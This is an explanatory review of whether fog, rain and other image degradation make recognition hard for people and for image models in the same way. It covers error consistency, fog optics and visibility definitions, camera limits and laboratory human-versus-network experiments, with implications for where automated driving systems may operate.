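# Fog, Rain and Image Recognition: Where Human Difficulty and Machine Difficulty Differ

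## What difficulty means for people and for image models

Image recognition is the task of identifying what a picture shows. People do it without noticing, and computer models trained on large collections of photographs now do it well enough to help drive cars. People and models do not always make mistakes on the same pictures. A driver struggles to make out a foggy street, where a grey shape might be a van or a bus shelter, but sees a road worker in a bright yellow jacket at once. The jacket may not help a camera system. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, and *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), suggests that clothes meant to make pedestrians more visible to drivers may keep automatic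 braking systems from detecting them.

The person deciding when a camera system may run can most easily judge the conditions by eye, ruling out fog because it looks hard and allowing a clear afternoon because it looks easy. This relies on the assumption of shared difficulty, which is that what makes recognition hard for people predicts what makes it hard for a model well enough to decide where a system may operate. Testing the assumption requires care with the word "hard", because researchers measure difficulty differently for people and for models, and the two can agree in one sense of the word while disagreeing in another.

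### What image models put out, and how they learn it

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "bus", usually with a score for every label on a fixed list. An object detector lists the objects in a picture, each with a class and a location, normally a box around it. It can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot, such as missing a pedestrian altogether or putting the box in the wrong place. A vision-language model connects pictures with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture, so it can serve as a classifier for any list of captions. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini take a picture and a question and write an answer.

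*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) leaves single-label classifiers out of its safety analysis because a driving system must locate objects as well as label them. Controlled comparisons between people and models mostly use classifiers, so their findings about which pictures are hard apply only indirectly to a braking system.

All of these models are deep neural networks, functions built from simple units joined by millions of connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an image, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times with new images. The right answer depends on the kind of model. For a classifier, it is a label that a person gave the image, and for a detector, it is a set of boxes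 that a person drew. CLIP learned from images and the text that accompanied them on the web; its training rewarded matching an image with its own caption and penalised matching it with other captions. Models that write answers learn mostly to produce the next piece of text, given the image and the text so far.

A network learns which features are relevant from its training data alone, as Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) stress in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, and its errors follow from that. They describe experiments in which networks trained on one image distortion outperformed people on that distortion but improved little or not at all on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white pixels) did not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. Abrecht and colleagues note that many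 detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

The general name for this trouble is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on. Whether fog is a shift depends on the training set as much as on the fog. Koopman similarly argues that what matters about a rare event is whether the training data contain enough examples of it, not whether a person thinks it is rare. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found blurred, noisy and weather-damaged pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images. A model trained on LAION has therefore already been trained on kinds of damage that are new to a model trained on the tidier ImageNet photographs. Nobody has a list of everything a person has seen, so, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines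 Fail Like Humans?*, it is unclear what a shift would even mean for a person.

### Human, judged and machine difficulty

Human difficulty is how much a condition or image lowers people's recognition accuracy or raises the viewing time they need. Accuracy separates easy pictures from hard ones only when the exposure is short. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) analysed experiments in which observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 16 categories. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), laboratory participants who had ten seconds to look named nearly everything correctly.

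Mayo and colleagues measured the difficulty of 4,771 photographs of household objects by how long people needed to see them. They showed each photograph for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed it with a pattern that cuts short further processing, and asked participants to choose one of 50 labels. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which half the participants named the object. Only seven people saw each image at each duration, so the estimate for a single image is rough, but estimates for groups of images are more reliable. The experimenters also cropped each photograph around its object, which removed the clutter. In *How hard can it be?* (2017), clutter is part of the difficulty, and the task is closer to what a driver does in fog. The paper measures, for 11,540 photographs, how long a person needs to decide whether a given kind of object is present.

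Judged difficulty is a person's opinion of how hard an image looks, and it may not match performance. In a 2023 workshop paper, *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues drew ten images at random from a dataset in which people had recorded their confidence as low, medium or high. On three of the images, people were equally accurate but differed greatly in confidence. On two, a model's confidence was low where people's was medium to high. Ten images show little more than that such differences can occur. But an engineer looking at a photograph of a wet road in a planning meeting has only judged difficulty to go on, because no one there is testing how well people recognize the image when it is shown for 50 milliseconds.

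Machine difficulty is how much a condition or image raises the error of one particular trained model. Such scores change with the training set, the network's design and the training procedure, so Mayo and colleagues do not accept them as an objective measure of an image's difficulty. In their data, ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took in their own homes, is harder for models than ImageNet, but the spread of human difficulty is almost the same in both sets.

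Researchers often corrupt images to make them harder to recognize. A corruption is a change to an image, such as added fog, blur or noise, that leaves the correct label unchanged. Its severity is its strength setting, and the settings are usually ordered by how bad the result looks to a person. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) strongly influenced this usage. Its test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions, including fog, frost and snow, at five severities each.

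Fog at severity 3 need not be as difficult as noise at severity 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by dividing each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Xu and colleagues object that this replaces one arbitrary scale with another, and propose human accuracy as the common scale. Setting severities with standard measures of image similarity does not remove the problem either. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten corruptions, but at severity 5, three classifiers built on CLIP still ranged from 5 to 9% accuracy under Gaussian noise and from 47 to 54% when patches of the picture were blanked out.

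A slice is a subset of test images that share a property, such as low sun or reflective clothing, and are scored separately. An average score can hide poor performance on a slice. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of current benchmark performance comes from images that are easy for people, and a detector could miss every worker in yellow with little effect on its overall score if the test set contained few of them.

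### The four cases

Human and machine difficulty together give four cases, and a limit that somebody sets by eye has a different result in each.

| Case | What happens if the human eye sets the limit |
|---|---|
| Hard for neither | The system runs, and works |
| Hard for the model only | The system runs, and fails |
| Hard for people only | The system stays parked, though it would have worked |
| Hard for both | The system stays parked, rightly |

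The assumption that people and image models find the same images difficult is wrong in the two middle rows. This mistake leads to a loss of service in one row and may injure someone in the other.

Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, sorted 10,000 small photographs along these lines. They used disagreement among 51 human labels per picture as the sign of human difficulty, and compared it with the results of a network that classified 89.93% of the set correctly. The network got some pictures wrong that people found simple. It labelled an aeroplane seen squarely from the side as a ship, and it misclassified other aeroplanes apparently because their vapour trails looked like the neck or leg of a bird. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are partly guesswork. The training photographs most similar to the side-on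 aeroplane mostly showed aeroplanes at an angle, which fits the error but doesn't prove its cause.

Image models correctly recognised some pictures that were hard for people, and the training set often contained a near-identical photograph of these. Meng and colleagues attribute these successes to luck or memorisation. That explanation is too narrow for stronger models. Li and colleagues tested distortions that they had designed to be absent even from web-scale training sets, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

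Choosing pictures that people fail on, in order to find ones that are hard only for people, guarantees a low human score. Any guesser whose errors are unrelated to people's will then appear to be ahead. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) concerns a different task, physical reasoning about videos, but the same problem applies. On the items that fewer than half the people got right, people averaged 30.7% and the video model V-JEPA2 averaged 50.4%, which was close to chance. A convincing example needs a model that scores well above chance as well as above people.

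### Three questions about agreement

"Do people and models find the same things hard?" runs three questions together.

Agreement between human and machine difficulty may mean that a condition lowers accuracy for both people and models. A severe enough condition nearly always does this, since damage that wipes out the object leaves nothing to recognise. Such agreement is weak support for the assumption that human difficulty is a guide to machine difficulty. Suppose fog lowers people's accuracy from 96% to 90% and a model's from 90% to 35%. Both have fallen, but a limit based on people's six-point drop would be badly wrong for the model.

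Comparing difficulty may also mean asking whether conditions rank in the same order for people and models. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (2016), they mostly did. Turning an object in depth, so that another side shows, was the hardest change for both, followed by a change of size, then rotation within the picture, then position. Rankings of weather and noise are less reliable, because whether fog ranks as harder than noise depends on how much of each the experimenter added. The order can also change with the task, even when the corruptions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that blanked-out patches were the mildest of their ten corruptions for all three classifiers on ImageNet. On a set of bird photographs, fog was the mildest for one classifier, and a different pattern of missing pixels was the mildest for the other two.

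The strictest way to compare human and machine difficulty is to check whether people and models get the same images wrong. A person and a model can each classify 80 of 100 foggy images correctly and have no errors in common. The overlap in their errors determines whether a person looking at a particular scene can foresee the model's mistake, but accuracy doesn't measure it.

Geirhos and colleagues measure it with error consistency, written κ. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, then

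expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images, their expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 images, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They then share eight errors out of a possible twenty, compared with the four expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, 1 means errors on exactly the same images, and a negative value means less overlap than chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, κ would be 0.25 if one observer copied a quarter of the other's responses and gave the rest independently.

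The score, κ, cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart. If a person is right on 95 of 100 images and a model on 60, κ can reach at most about 0.15, even if the model also fails on every image the person gets wrong. κ is 0 if exactly one of the two makes no errors, and undefined if neither makes any. It is therefore of little use on clear pictures, where people rarely make errors. For the worker in the yellow jacket, the model's error rate on that slice is more useful. κ is also imprecise in small experiments. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier comparison. Finally, κ ignores which wrong label was chosen. If a person takes a blurred dog for a cat and a model takes it for a boat, that counts as agreement, so Xu and colleagues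 also count how often both choose the same wrong label.

### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the operational design domain (ODD) specifies where a system may run. The 2021 version of the standard SAE J3016, as quoted by Abrecht and colleagues, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

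An operational design domain (ODD) includes weather as an environmental restriction because rain and fog change what a camera records, a wet road lengthens braking, and an operator can check the forecast before sending a vehicle out. Standards grade weather by quantities such as visibility distance. But an ODD describes conditions in human terms, and Abrecht and colleagues distinguish it from the pixels or laser points that the network processes. The words "fog" and "clear" each cover a vast range of pixel patterns, some of them plentiful in a given training set and some missing from it.

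## What fog and rain do to an image, to the eye and to a camera

Fog changes an image according to a fairly simple physical law. It is a cloud of tiny water droplets, which scatter some of an object's light out of the line of sight, so less of it reaches the eye or camera. The droplets also scatter daylight into the line of sight, and this extra light, called airlight, covers the scene with a pale veil. *Measurement of Visibility*, a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) guidance chapter, notes that most of the airlight comes from air quite close to the observer, although people tend to think otherwise.

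### The fog equation

In uniform fog, every metre of air removes the same fraction of the light passing through it. After d metres the fraction left is

t = exp(−βd)

where β, the extinction coefficient, is larger in thicker fog. As the object's own light fades, airlight takes its place, until at a great distance only airlight remains. If the brightness of that distant grey is A, a pixel that shows an object at distance d has the value

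pixel = scene × t + A × (1 − t)

where "scene" is the value the pixel would have on a clear day. Programs that add fog to clear photographs apply this equation to each pixel, so they need to know how far away everything is. Ozdag, Raj and colleagues, in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, worked out the distances from pairs of street photographs that two cameras took side by side. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used a network that estimates distance from a single picture.

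Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. For an object in front of distant fog, the background is A. Subtracting A from both sides of the equation gives pixel − A = (scene − A) × t, and dividing by A gives

C = C₀ × exp(−βd)

where C₀ is the object's contrast from close up. A pedestrian in front of a parked van fares much the same. Both receive the same airlight, and the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. The law assumes even fog and even lighting along the whole path, so it fits a grey morning better than a night street, where headlamps light up the fog just in front of the car.

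### Where the human eye enters the definition of visibility

Weather reports give visibility in metres instead of β. Observers used to look for dark objects at known distances, such as trees or church towers, and report the farthest one they could still recognise against the sky. To replace the observer with an instrument, meteorologists had to choose a contrast below which people can no longer see an object. Koschmieder, who published the contrast law in 1924, proposed 0.02. According to WMO, other proposals ranged from 0.0077 to 0.2, and aviation settled on 0.05 because runway markings stand out less from the ground than a dark object does from the sky. The American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* explains that a fixed threshold removes differences between observers.

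With a threshold of 5%, visibility V is the distance at which exp(−βV) = 0.05, so

V = ln(20) / β ≈ 3/β

Fog by definition reduces visibility to below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre, as *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) points out. With Koschmieder's 2% contrast threshold, visibility in the same fog would be about 30% longer.

Most weather stations now measure visibility with sensors. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* defines what they measure as the length of air that cuts a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. The figure is 5% because that makes the result roughly match what people ordinarily mean by visibility, according to a note in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The definition also weights the colours in the beam by how sensitive the average human eye is to each.

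β describes the air alone, but the 3 in 3/β comes from people. A visibility of 100 m is roughly the distance at which a person loses sight of a dark object against the sky. A camera may still record the object beyond that distance, and a model may fail to recognise it well short of it. WMO also advises more care with these figures in rain and snow than in fog.

### When rescaling brings the object back

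Suppose visibility is 100 m, so β is about 0.03 per metre. A camera stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, in proportion to the light, and the distant fog has the value 200. An object with a contrast of 0.4 would have the value 120 on a clear day, 80 less than the fog.

| Distance | Light left (t) | Pixel value of the object | Difference from the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 22% | 182 | 18 |
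| 100 m | 5% | 196 | 4 |
| 150 m | 1.1% | 199.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary image files give bright tones fewer steps than this linear scale does, which would roughly halve the differences.

A program can subtract most of the veil and stretch what remains over the full range from black to white. In a perfect recording, this would recover the object at any distance. In *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, Treibitz and Schechner showed this on a simulated hazy picture without noise, where stretching revealed objects in areas that had looked blank. After they added slight noise, stretching no longer recovered small, distant details, because it amplifies the noise as much as the object.

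Airlight adds noise. The number of photons arriving varies randomly from moment to moment, and the variation grows with brightness. Software can subtract the average airlight but not the random variation, and a better camera can't remove it either.

Suppose the noise in the example is typically two steps per pixel. The object's difference from the fog is then nine times the noise at 50 m, twice the noise at 100 m, and less than half of it at 150 m, where a single pixel is almost useless for detecting the object. But averaging a patch of 10 by 10 pixels cuts the noise to 0.2 steps, so the difference of 0.9 steps at 150 m stands out again. A van that fills many pixels therefore stays detectable in fog that hides a cyclist at the same distance.

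Treibitz and Schechner photographed a hazy village 18 km away with a 300 mm lens, and stretching the contrast revealed houses about 10 m across. At 90 mm, the houses disappeared, even though each pixel still covered only 1.6 m. They attribute the loss to noise, which is harder to average out when each house covers far fewer pixels. They calculated that the smallest recoverable object was 3 to 8 m across at 300 mm and 16 to 39 m at 90 mm, depending on the colour channel.

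Rounding can cause a loss of contrast that stretching cannot undo. At 200 m, the object in the example would have the value 199.8, which the camera stores as 200, the same as the fog. A little noise helps, because it lowers some of the object's pixels to 199, and an average over enough of them is slightly darker than the fog.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit Through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, photographed a test chart from 16 m away in a fog chamber and found both limits. Coarse brightness steps limited a camera with 256 brightness levels, and noise limited a camera with 65,536. Contrast-enhancing software let the first camera work in about 12% more fog, measured as β times distance, but helped less with small details. Outdoors, with the chart 5 km away, averaging 200 frames from the second camera extended its range by a factor of 1.2. Recording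 those frames at ten per second took 20 seconds, which is too long for a moving car.

### What rain adds

Raindrops are far larger than fog droplets and much farther apart, so nearby drops remain distinct instead of blending into an even veil. Each falling drop acts as a wide-angle lens that sends light from much of the surroundings towards the viewer, and it usually looks brighter than the scene behind it. The drop moves during the exposure, so it appears as a streak. Garg and Nayar's *When Does a Camera See Rain?* showed that the visibility of rain depends strongly on the camera's exposure time and depth of field, and that the right settings can reduce or even remove it. A longer exposure makes each streak longer and fainter, but it also blurs moving traffic.

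People look past rain streaks fairly easily because each streak covers any one spot only for an instant. Software that compares successive frames can use the same fact, but when software processes each frame separately, the streaks remain as fine, bright lines across the objects it has to recognise.

Drops that stick to the glass are a more serious problem for a camera. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes a droplet on the windscreen as an unwanted lens that distorts the picture and blurs it locally. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) notes that such drops also vary more in shape, size and position than falling streaks do. Autofocus can make the problem worse by focusing on the drops and blurring the road, a fault that *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) aims to cover in its collection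 of test pictures. Fog can also wet the glass, and *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) lists condensation on the lens as a further cause of blur and shadow in fog.

A driver can look past most of these drops. A drop 3 mm wide on a windscreen 70 cm from the eye covers about a quarter of a degree of the view. The same drop 3 cm in front of a camera covers nearly 6 degrees, enough to blur a pedestrian at almost any distance. The driver's eyes stay focused on the road, each eye sees past the drop from a slightly different position, and a small head movement reveals whatever was behind it. A camera fixed to the car can do none of this. Manufacturers therefore place the front camera behind the part of the windscreen that the wiper sweeps, but side and rear cameras often have no wiper. Software only partly makes up for water on the lens, according to *A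 Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), which describes using air to protect the lens. The view from the driver's seat could therefore seem acceptable while a single drop covers most of what a side camera needs to record.

Spray and wet roads cause problems for both drivers and cameras. The tyres of the vehicle ahead throw up a dense cloud of fine drops that moves with the vehicle and hides its lower half. A dry road scatters light in all directions, but a film of water reflects it like a mirror, so lane markings fade and a reflection appears below every lamp. A driver who loses sight of a lorry in thick spray remembers that it was there a moment ago, and knows that the lights shining up from the road are reflections. A vision system needs memory from frame to frame to keep track of the lorry, and suitable training to recognise the reflections.

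### How people see in fog

Human vision partly corrects for low contrast, though it cannot recover an object whose contrast has fallen below the detection threshold. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) summarise the classic experiments in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. People are most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness, about two to four light-dark cycles per degree of view, and least sensitive to very broad or very fine ones. The weak response to broad, smooth changes makes vision less dependent on the lighting, and it should also help people to discount a smooth veil of airlight. Once a pattern is well above the threshold, its contrast looks the same whether it is coarse or fine. This effect, called contrast constancy, lets a car keep its appearance as it drives away. The visual system also becomes more sensitive to contrast after some time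 in low-contrast surroundings.

Fog also affects how fast people think they are going. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, reported that drivers in fog think they are driving far more slowly than they are, and therefore speed up. This explanation became popular, but Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, found the opposite in a driving simulator with a panoramic screen. The results differ because earlier simulations had lowered the contrast of everything equally, near or far, which Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, compares to looking through a fogged-up windscreen. In real fog, the road just ahead stays fairly clear and the distance fades, because contrast falls with distance by the factor exp(−βd).

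Pretto and colleagues tested both kinds of fog, matched for overall contrast. They asked ten experienced drivers to hold, without a speedometer, speeds they had practised in clear conditions. The drivers averaged 85 km/h in clear conditions, 71 km/h in severe fog that thickened with distance, and 101 km/h under a severe uniform loss of contrast. In another experiment, an artificial "anti-fog" that hid the near road and left the distance clear raised the average from 68 to 104 km/h. Pretto and colleagues conclude that perceived speed depends on where in the view contrast is lost, particularly on how the centre compares with the edges. Culham points out that nearness or height in the view could explain the results equally well. The simulated roadside was also bare grass, without the trees and signs that drivers might use to judge their speed. *The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception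 of vehicle speed* reports a similar pattern among pedestrians watching approaching vehicles, which seemed slower when contrast fell uniformly.

Fog also makes objects seem farther away. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) summarises fog-chamber experiments in which people's spoken estimates of distance were 20 to 30% longer in fog by day than in clear air, and as much as 55 to 60% longer at night. Instead of using spoken estimates, Dong and colleagues had participants in virtual reality place a basketball in clear air at what seemed the same distance as a red ball in fog. The red ball seemed farther away in thicker fog, but in the first experiment, with 20 people, only the results for the thickest fog, equivalent to a visibility of about 50 m, differed reliably from those for clear air.

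These errors help make fog dangerous for human drivers, but an image classifier makes no directly comparable errors. A car measures its own speed at the wheels, whatever the weather. Accident rates among human drivers in fog reflect misjudged speed and distance as well as failures to recognise things, so they are a poor estimate of how hard fog is for a model.

### Contrast in trained networks

A network has no built-in adaptation of this kind unless its designers add one, and its response to faint patterns depends largely on its training. Cai and colleagues showed 45 image models a plain grey field and the same field with a faint pattern, then measured how much each model's internal description of the picture changed. No model's sensitivity followed the human curve for barely visible patterns. Some models, such as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded erratically as the pattern became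 finer or coarser. All the models lost sensitivity in dim pictures faster than people do, and Cai and colleagues suspect this is because most training photographs are well exposed.

The models matched people much better on patterns that people can easily see. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without labels, roughly matched people in how far a strong background pattern hides a fainter one, and they showed some contrast constancy. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because natural photographs are full of patterns on top of other patterns but rarely show a faint pattern on a plain background. Distant objects in fog are close to that rare case. If the explanation is right, training on plenty of foggy images should change the result, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test recognition, so a model could respond weakly to a faint shape and still name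 it correctly.

Cai and colleagues had to change the models to accept finer brightness values, because ordinary 8-bit pictures often round brightness by more than the smallest contrast a person can detect. A driver looking directly at a faint shape in fog may therefore have information that an 8-bit camera did not record.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small open models that answer in words by showing them faint patterns and asking, in 25 different wordings, whether a pattern was there. No model matched both the shape and the level of the human sensitivity curve. Correlation with the curve's shape ranged from 0.31 for the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 for the smaller one. Most models fell short mainly on coarse patterns, which could matter in fog, where a large dim outline is often all that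 remains. Some models' answers also changed considerably with the wording, so part of the measured difference may come from language rather than vision.

### What no observer can recover

One strong physical reason to expect people and models to struggle with the same images is that thick enough fog must make both fail, however good they are. Suppose the fog is so thick that a camera's picture of an empty road and its picture of the same road with a pedestrian differ only by random noise. Neither a person nor a model then has any basis for telling the two pictures apart, and further processing can't help because it has only the picture to work with. A driver looking at the road directly is limited in the same way, because the eye can't use light that never reaches it.

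This argument sets a limit for the best possible observer, and a particular model may fall short of it. At 30 m in the worked example, the object still differs from the fog by about 33 steps, or 16 times the noise, and a pedestrian at that distance usually fills hundreds of pixels. The image therefore contains enough signal to detect the pedestrian, so if a detector misses them, the cause is its training or design.

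The limit also differs between a driver and a camera on the same road, because they don't receive the same light. A longer lens or finer brightness steps can extend the camera's limit, and a wet lens can reduce it to nearly zero. For a good model on a good camera, the limit may be well beyond the official visibility.

Fog and rain affect other sensors differently. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which cross the fog twice. If fog dims the laser as much as it dims visible light, only about 0.25% of the light survives the round trip to an object at the visibility distance. Fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse, and Mohamed and Huang note that this can cause false detections and distort the shapes of real objects. Radar uses waves a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Heavy rain weakens the signal more, and radar shows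 much less detail than a camera.

Thermal cameras record the heat that people and engines give off, so they need no daylight and often work better than ordinary cameras in thin fog, though thick fog blocks them too. Water and ordinary windscreen glass are nearly opaque to them. In the tests reported in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the ordinary camera gave a sharper picture than the thermal one when no drops were in the way. A car that combines these sensors may follow a vehicle that its driver can't see in fog but still depend on its ordinary camera to read a road sign.

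## Laboratory tests of people and networks on the same degraded images

Optics limits how well any observer can recognize a degraded image, but people and networks both fall short of that limit, possibly by different amounts and on different pictures. Since 2017, researchers have compared the two by degrading photographs in controlled ways and having people and networks classify them. In the first of these experiments, people did much better than networks on most kinds of degradation. By 2021 the best networks did better than people on most kinds, but people and networks still misclassified different pictures.

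### How the comparison works

Most of the experiments follow a procedure from Felix Wichmann's laboratory at the University of Tübingen, which *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. A participant sits in a dark room with their head on a chin rest and looks at a small square at the centre of a screen. After 300 milliseconds a photograph replaces the square for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of noise covers the same spot for another 200. Sixteen icons then appear, for categories such as car, truck, bicycle, dog and bottle, and the participant has 1.5 seconds to click on one. Participants should guess if they are unsure, and pure guessing scores 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

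The network gets the same kind of photograph and the same 16 choices. A standard network has 1,000 labels, more than a hundred of them dog breeds, so the experimenters add up its scores for the labels in each category. The category with the highest total counts as the network's answer.

The short exposure makes the comparison between people and networks fairer. These networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output, but the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and a person with more time can look at several parts of the picture. An exposure of 200 milliseconds allows only one glance, and the patch of noise limits the feedback. The dark room, calibrated screen and fixed viewing distance make a faint picture equally faint for every participant. Few people take part, often only four to six per experiment, but each judges more than a thousand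 pictures.

These controlled tests differ from driving in ways that mostly make the task harder for people. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The pictures are also still and small. Each covers 3 degrees of the view, about the width of a car 35 m away. A driver can watch a grey shape in the fog for several seconds as it grows, and knows that most large shapes on a road are vehicles. Wichmann and Geirhos add that people use vision to judge distances and find their way, which naming objects does not test.

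In one respect the laboratory task is easier than driving. Every photograph contains one of the 16 kinds of object and appears at a known place and moment, so participants never have to decide whether anything is there, which is often the main question for a driver in fog. These scores therefore measure how well people recognise an object at a glance when they expect one, and a driver could do better or worse.

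### People ahead in 2017 and 2018

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used a looser procedure. They recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs, some clear and others blurred or noisy, into ten breeds. Participants could look for as long as they liked, typically about six seconds for a clear photograph, and could bring up example pictures of each breed. Three well-known networks did about as well as people on clear photographs but much worse than people on blurred or noisy ones. Fine-tuning the networks, which means training them further on new examples, improved their performance but did not close the gap, even when the new examples had the same kind of damage as the test photographs.

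People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks did the opposite. Both received the same strength settings, so the choice of settings can't explain this reversal.

The exact scores are hard to interpret because the method rewarded lucky guesses. Each picture first appeared at the strongest setting, and came back in a milder form only if the answer was wrong. This stopped people from recognising a damaged picture that they had already seen clearly, but a correct answer also counted for all the milder settings. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would be right at least once in five attempts on 41% of the pictures. A network that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from further attempts, and at high distortion the networks without fine-tuning put most pictures into one or two breeds. The scores at the strongest setting are more reliable because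 they come from a single attempt per picture.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), suggests that people's lead did not depend on long viewing. Eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds and chose among easy categories such as elephant and flamingo. They did far better than networks trained only on clear pictures. Fine-tuned networks came close to people at most strengths of blur and noise, but fell behind at the strongest. Dodge and Karam consider the comparison with fine-tuned networks fairer, because people may have seen blurred and noisy pictures before the experiment.

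Noise produced a much larger gap in the Tübingen experiments. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), a moderate amount of noise lowered people's accuracy from 80.5 to 75.1%. VGG-16, the strongest of three networks, was more accurate than people without noise, but the same noise lowered its accuracy from 89.9 to 44.0%. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 70.0 to 19.3%.

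The networks' wrong answers were also much less varied than people's. At a higher noise level, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

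The 2018 experiments extended the comparison to twelve kinds of change and 82,880 human trials. The networks roughly matched people on black-and-white pictures and on pictures with reversed colours. People did better on everything else. Their lead was small for reduced contrast and for two changes to the balance and alignment of coarse and fine patterns. It was larger for noise, blur, rotation, the removal of coarse patterns, and three versions of the eidolon distortion, which imitates how objects look from the corner of the eye.

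Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on the damaged pictures. These networks, which Wichmann and Geirhos's review also describes, beat people on the one kind of damage they had learned but often failed on others. Training on more kinds did not solve the problem. Two networks learned eight kinds each and did well on all of them, but they were right only 11 to 14% of the time on a kind of noise left out of their training. Networks trained on that noise scored above 70%. To people, the omitted noise looks much like the noise included in training, so looking at the pictures would not have revealed which one would cause trouble.

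Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that people might have outperformed the networks simply because they have met fog and snow, both in their own lives and during evolution. They answered this objection with the eidolons, which hardly anyone can have seen before. At one medium strength, people named 75.3% of the eidolons correctly and the networks averaged 38.3%. So people can cope with some distortions that are new to them, but experience may still help with familiar ones such as fog. The 2018 paper also says that raindrops or snowflakes in front of an object hardly impair human recognition, but its experiments included neither.

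### Reduced contrast, the nearest test to fog

Of all these kinds of damage, reduced contrast is the most like fog. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the experimenters changed each pixel to

new value = c × old value + (1 − c) / 2

where c is the contrast level. This has the same form as the fog equation, with c in place of the fraction of light left, t, and an airlight of 0.5, or mid-grey. It is as if the whole scene lay at one distance in a dull grey fog. At a contrast of 5%, that distance equals the meteorological visibility. Real fog is usually brighter, and it hides distant objects more than near ones.

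In the 2017 experiment, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each correctly named about 91 to 94% of the pictures at full contrast, and AlexNet named 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, people, AlexNet and GoogLeNet were at chance, while VGG-16 was still right 17.5% of the time. Rounding had removed most of the picture at that level, since 1% of the range from 0 to 255 leaves only about four shades of grey. In the 2018 test, people did slightly better than GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the three networks tested.

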